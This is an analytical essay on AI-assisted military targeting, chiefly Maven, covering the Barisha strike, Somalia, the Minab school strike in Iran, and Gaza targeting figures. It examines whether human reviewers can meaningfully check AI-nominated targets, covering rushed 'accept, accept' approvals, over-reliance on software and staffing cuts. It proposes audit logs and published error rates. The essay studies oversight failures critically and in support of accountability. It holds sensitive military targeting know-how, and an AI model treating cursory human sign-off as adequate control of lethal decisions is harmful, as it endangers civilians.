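The best-documented case of people attacking something that American software had flagged is from October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that revealed the software's role this year. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound when the software, Maven, detected a vehicle human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

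The vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it, which a program that detects vehicles cannot determine. An analyst who had followed the vehicle from the olive press might have had some idea. The sudden alert gave the commander a location but no record of where the vehicle had been. Without the alert, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. If it had been carrying fighters, the alert could have saved American soldiers.

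Maven also arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that US special forces used. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that the campaign there was "more of a free-for-all" than the wars in Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the software was introduced, and finds no evidence for its advocates' claim that it would reduce harm.

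The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, so outsiders have to compare the years before and after it arrived. But the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty about a strike's effects. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that the military could attack anyone it considered a member of the militant group Al Shabab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and with less vetting by other agencies. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and that Trump's first term had a record number of them.

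More strikes would cause more civilian deaths even if each strike was as careful as before. Looser rules could also raise the number of deaths per strike. If they doubled that number and Maven by itself would have cut it by a quarter, deaths per strike would still rise by half, and Maven would look harmful even though it had helped. The same rise could occur if Maven had increased deaths per strike and the rules had mattered less. The Somali record therefore undermines the claim that Maven is known to protect civilians, but it is weak evidence that Maven endangered them.

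### How long a review takes

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 afterwards. She describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target.

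One man's description is not enough to establish how common this is or how often he was wrong to accept a target. If the targets had passed a strict test under the same conditions, people who trust a proven record would see no harm in his clicking to accept them, but they would have no reason to count him as a safeguard.

Properly checking 5,000 targets a day, at ten minutes each, would take about 833 staff hours daily, compared with about 28 at 20 seconds each.

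| Time per target | Hours for 500 targets | Hours for 1,000 | Hours for 5,000 | People needed for 5,000, on twelve-hour shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 3 | 6 | 28 | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 17 | 33 | 167 | 14 |
| 10 minutes | 83 | 167 | 833 | 70 |
| 1 hour | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 417 |

The table assumes one reviewer per target and no breaks, so the real numbers would be higher. Fourteen people can give 1,000 targets about ten minutes each. If the software improves and produces 5,000 targets, the same 14 people have two minutes for each.

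A headquarters that processes 5,000 targets needs to examine closely only those it may strike. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to an estimate by the think tank CSIS that Newsmax reports. At 500 a day, seven people, a small number for a headquarters running a war, could spend ten minutes on each target.

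The Israeli figures give a similar result. In early November 2023, Israel's military said that its targeting division, which used Gospel, had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza in about four weeks. That is about 440 a day, which seven people could also review at ten minutes per target. At the same pace, 37 people could review Lavender's reported 37,000 names in two weeks. But ten minutes is very little time to decide whether a man is a fighter. At two hours per name, the review would take 440 people two weeks, which an army might find much harder to arrange.

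### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reports.

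The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images show that the walls and entrances separating it from the base were finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found the school had its own website. But the main American intelligence database for targeting still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

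NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images, which did not show the school. Judging by the commercial images, however, pictures from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or may have shown changes that the officials missed.

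The Pentagon did not appear to have published its findings by late November. A preliminary review had concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible, and a full investigation began that month. In April, investigators sent their findings to US Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the strike. An official told Egypt Independent that the report was then delayed by the need to examine failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold the report at least until after the elections. The House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill would both force its release.

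In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said that in Minab the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report, which is not binding, concerns what the United States owed the people in the school. That obligation does not depend on whether the mistake began with a person or a program.

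### What part AI had in Minab

The earliest accounts of the strike on a school in Iran mostly cleared the software. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry said in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and that Claude does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officers and others who blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a program could have found the school by comparing old and new images or just searching the internet.

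Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. This figure has little relevance to Minab, because it measures how well Maven recognises objects in images, and the site's location had been on file for years.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September gave the software a larger role. They said the Minab site was entered into Maven with its outdated label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff once needed hours to prepare such lists and check them against an operation's objectives, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The officials said some people at Centcom relied on the software too much because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps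 in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

All of these accounts may be true. People created the error and failed to correct it, and Maven then passed it on. If the officials are right, some of the people who might have caught the error held back because they thought the software would have warned them. Researchers on alarms call this reliance, but Maven apparently had no alarm for outdated records, so the lack of a warning gave those people no additional reason to trust the Minab entry.

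Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some. Suppose 20 entries in 1,000 are out of date and reviewers catch 12 of them without the function, so eight get through. If the function catches half of the 20, it helps as long as reviewers keep checking as before. But if they stop checking, ten get through instead of eight.

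The public accounts do not show that AI chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The accounts of over-reliance come from anonymous officials, who may prefer to blame a program or another department, and Palantir has an interest in denying fault. The full report could settle some of this if it includes records of what Maven displayed and what staff did with it.

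Human approval did not prevent the strike on the school, although American targeting normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If five reviewers each independently caught half of all bad entries, only about 3 per cent would get past all of them. But if all five work from the same outdated record, an error that the first reviewer misses will probably get past the rest. Albergotti's sources said that people would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt this one without comparing old and new images.

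Extra time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at something other than the database entry, which listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Comparing a recent image with an old one might have revealed the playground within a minute.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike gives that warning some support, but outdated records could have led to the same strike in a slower war without AI, just as they led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

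### Who sets the pace

An enemy sometimes leaves no time for review. If the vehicle at Barisha had been heading for the American soldiers 300 metres away at 50 kilometres an hour, it would have reached them in about 22 seconds. A commander would have to decide based on what she already knew. The best way to give her more time is to detect vehicles when they are farther away, which software may be able to do.

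The school in Minab was a fixed site that had been separate from the base for about nine years, and the United States chose the day the war began. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets. The assault was meant to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which is a serious military reason for hitting many targets at once. But it does not explain why nobody had checked the site in the preceding months or years.

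Old entries may have gone unchecked because other work came first. The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to the Oman Observer. But checking old entries need not take many people. If an army kept 10,000 fixed sites on file and spent an hour a year comparing each with recent images, it would need about six full-time analysts.

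Review capacity also depended on staffing decisions. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Ten people could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in about a day and a half of twelve-hour shifts, but one person would need two weeks. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials said it was unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

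Defenders of speed can answer that a slower start might have let Iran kill people with missiles fired at American bases or at cities. This is a good reason to attack launchers quickly, but a weaker reason to attack every target on a long list on the first day. If planners had verified only 900 of 1,000 targets, they could have struck those and held back the other 100 until someone had looked at recent images. Waiting would have lost some targets, but few of them would have been buildings.

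In Gaza, some questions about a target were more urgent than others. A man's location can change in minutes, so it has to be confirmed quickly. Whether he is a fighter usually does not change overnight, and analysts can study his file for days before anyone looks for him. If the officers' account of 20-second reviews is right, the army rushed both questions, although the enemy had made only the first one urgent. The time pressure on the second would then be what Amoroso and colleagues call an induced shortage of time.

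### Records that would show the error rate

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often these systems are wrong in war. The closest available estimate is the 10 per cent error rate reported for Lavender, and Israel disputes the account it comes from. If the checkers compared the names with the same intelligence files used to produce them, they may also have missed errors in those files, which would make the figure too low.

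Counting known disasters does not show how often human review fails either. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, and the strike on the school in Minab became known because so many children died. If 50 of those targets had been wrong, many might have been empty warehouses or disused offices, which neither side would have had much reason to report.

A log of every direction, including those that people refused, would help here too. For each target, it would need to record the date of the newest evidence, the software's version and score, the reviewer's decision, and how long the review took. A team outside the targeting staff would then investigate a random sample using sources the software had not used, such as witnesses, new imagery or site visits. If the team examined 300 strikes and found 15 wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 3 and 8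 per cent.

Investigators could also use these records to answer the question that the Somali data cannot answer, by comparing strikes made with the software to strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. They would need to account for the fact that commanders may use the software for the harder cases.

Even a careful military has to decide whose findings on civilian deaths to accept. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there killed between 91 and 167 civilians over nearly 19 years, while the military has confirmed five. Airwars' figures rest partly on local reports that it judged fair, and the military may have had information that Airwars lacked. But those figures are 18 to 33 times the military's, so an error rate based on the military's count alone could make almost any system look safe. Oladipo reports that US Africa Command has also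 stopped giving reporters casualty estimates, a change the command describes as temporary.

An army could keep much of this information secret and still publish useful figures. It could report the number of nominations, the share that reviewers rejected, the median review time and the error rate in the audited sample without naming any site. Commanders need these figures more urgently than the public does, because they have to decide how much to rely on their reviewers.
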